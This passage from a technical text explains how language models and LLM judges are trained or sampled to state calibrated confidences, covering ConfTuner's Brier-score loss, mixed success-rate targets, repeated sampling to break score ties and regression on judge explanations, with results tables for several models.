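Training can also change the number that the model writes. In *ConfTuner*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models to state a confidence from 0 to 100 after an answer. Their loss extends the Brier score to all the numbers the model might have written:

loss = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

Here qᵢ is the probability that the model writes the number i, and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. If the answer is correct with probability η, the expected loss is η(1 − η) + Σ qᵢ(i/100 − η)². The model can minimise this by putting all its probability on the number closest to 100η, which is 67 when η = 0.667. Training therefore requires only a label for whether each answer was correct, without a target confidence.

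The researchers trained on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and tested on that dataset and four others. These are the averages over all five:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

This training can improve AUROC because it changes how the model uses its information about each question. Calibration improved most on the training dataset, where Llama's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041. On StrategyQA, its ECE fell only from 0.147 to 0.139.

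In one of their tests, which is closer to judging, the trained Llama model rated answers by GPT-4o. Its confidence had an ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's confidence in its own answers. A small trained model can therefore supply confidences for a commercial model that the evaluator can't train.

### Targets that remove differences within an item

In some training methods, the developer has the model answer each question many times, computes the share of correct answers, and trains the model to state that share as its confidence. This can improve calibration and pooled AUROC, because the model learns which questions are hard. But every answer to the same question gets the same target, so this training doesn't teach the model to tell correct answers to that question from incorrect ones.

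In their study of confidence priors, Wang and colleagues mix the success rate with the correctness of the individual answer:

target = λ × success rate + (1 − λ) × correctness

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 30 of 50 attempts. If the target is the success rate alone, it is 0.60 for all 50 answers, so all 30 × 20 = 600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer tie. With λ = 0.5, the target is 0.80 for right answers and 0.30 for wrong ones. The average target over the 50 answers is still the success rate, since 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.60. The gap between right and wrong answers to the same question is 1 − λ for any λ.

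The same reasoning applies to a judge of pull requests. In the running example, maintainers accepted one of three versions, so a success-rate target would be 0.33 for all three. The mixed targets would be 0.67 for version 3 and 0.17 for the other two.

The mixed targets are not calibrated. With λ = 0.5, every answer with a target above 0.5 is right and every one with a target below 0.5 is wrong, so a model that reproduced the targets perfectly would be underconfident. Wang and colleagues prove that the average target leads to the right confidence for the question as a whole under a loss such as the Brier score, but their fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the written numbers. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones could then write 0.80 in 60% of cases and 0.30 in the rest, instead of always writing 0.60.

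They use this fine-tuning as preparation for reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward of z − (c − z)² for an answer with correctness z and confidence c. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually writes. A model that almost never writes 0.30 gets almost no feedback on it, however appropriate it would be. The researchers therefore balanced the fine-tuning data so that each of 100 target values appeared equally often. They trained on wrong answers too, but only on the confidence, so that the model would not learn the faulty reasoning. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

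| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| fine-tuning only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| reinforcement learning only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| both | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

All the training questions were mathematical. On other subjects, fine-tuning alone nearly halved the ECE but lowered the AUROC. Combining it with reinforcement learning gave the best result in every column, and fine-tuning also helped four other reinforcement learning methods. But these AUROCs pool answers to different questions, so they could rise because the model had become better at recognising hard questions. They don't show how much discrimination the mixed target restored among answers to the same question.

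### Repeated sampling: breaking ties within an item

An evaluator who can't train the judge can run it several times and average the scores. Suppose the judge writes 0.80 for version 2 in 70% of runs and 0.75 in the rest, while for version 3 it writes 0.80 in 60% of runs and 0.85 in the rest. With one run each, the versions tie 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time. With five runs each, the averages tie only if all ten scores are 0.80, which happens about 1% of the time. The average estimates the expected score an evaluator could compute from token probabilities, so it is most useful when the provider hides those probabilities. Averaging helps only if the judge's scores vary between runs.

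Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation but doesn't correct a consistent mistake. If the judge tends to prefer the worse version, averaging more runs makes it more likely that the worse version will score higher.

Landesberg scored each response five times, using 500 prompts with four responses each. The share of prompts with a tie for the top score fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, or about 15 more correct choices. For most of the newly broken ties, the resulting choice was evidently little better than a random pick. The number of calls per prompt rose from 4 to 20.

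A version that uses fewer calls scores each response once and stops if the best one leads by at least 0.10. Otherwise it scores only the top two again, up to three times in total. In a simulation on the same data, this reached 51.0% with 7.7 calls per prompt.

The spread of the five scores correlated at 0.26 with how much better the best response was than the judge's pick, so it can help decide which prompts to send to a stronger judge. The top score's lead had almost no such correlation (0.01) because it was nearly always zero. Asking the judge for a 95% interval around its score worked as well as the spread, although the intervals contained the right value just 74% of the time. It only doubled the length of the judge's output.

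Repeated sampling improves calibration less reliably. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, replacing Qwen 32B's stated confidence with the share of ten verdicts that agreed lowered its ECE from 0.194 to 0.065 on human preferences but raised it from 0.107 to 0.198 on JudgeBench.

Regression on the judge's written evaluation can also break ties without more runs. Sahoo and colleagues fit a regression that predicts human ratings from the judge's score and a numerical representation of its explanation. Two versions with the same score usually have different explanations, so the regression can rank one above the other. Like a direct comparison of the two versions, the regression uses information that the score leaves out. Checking whether the new order is better requires labelled pairs from the same items.
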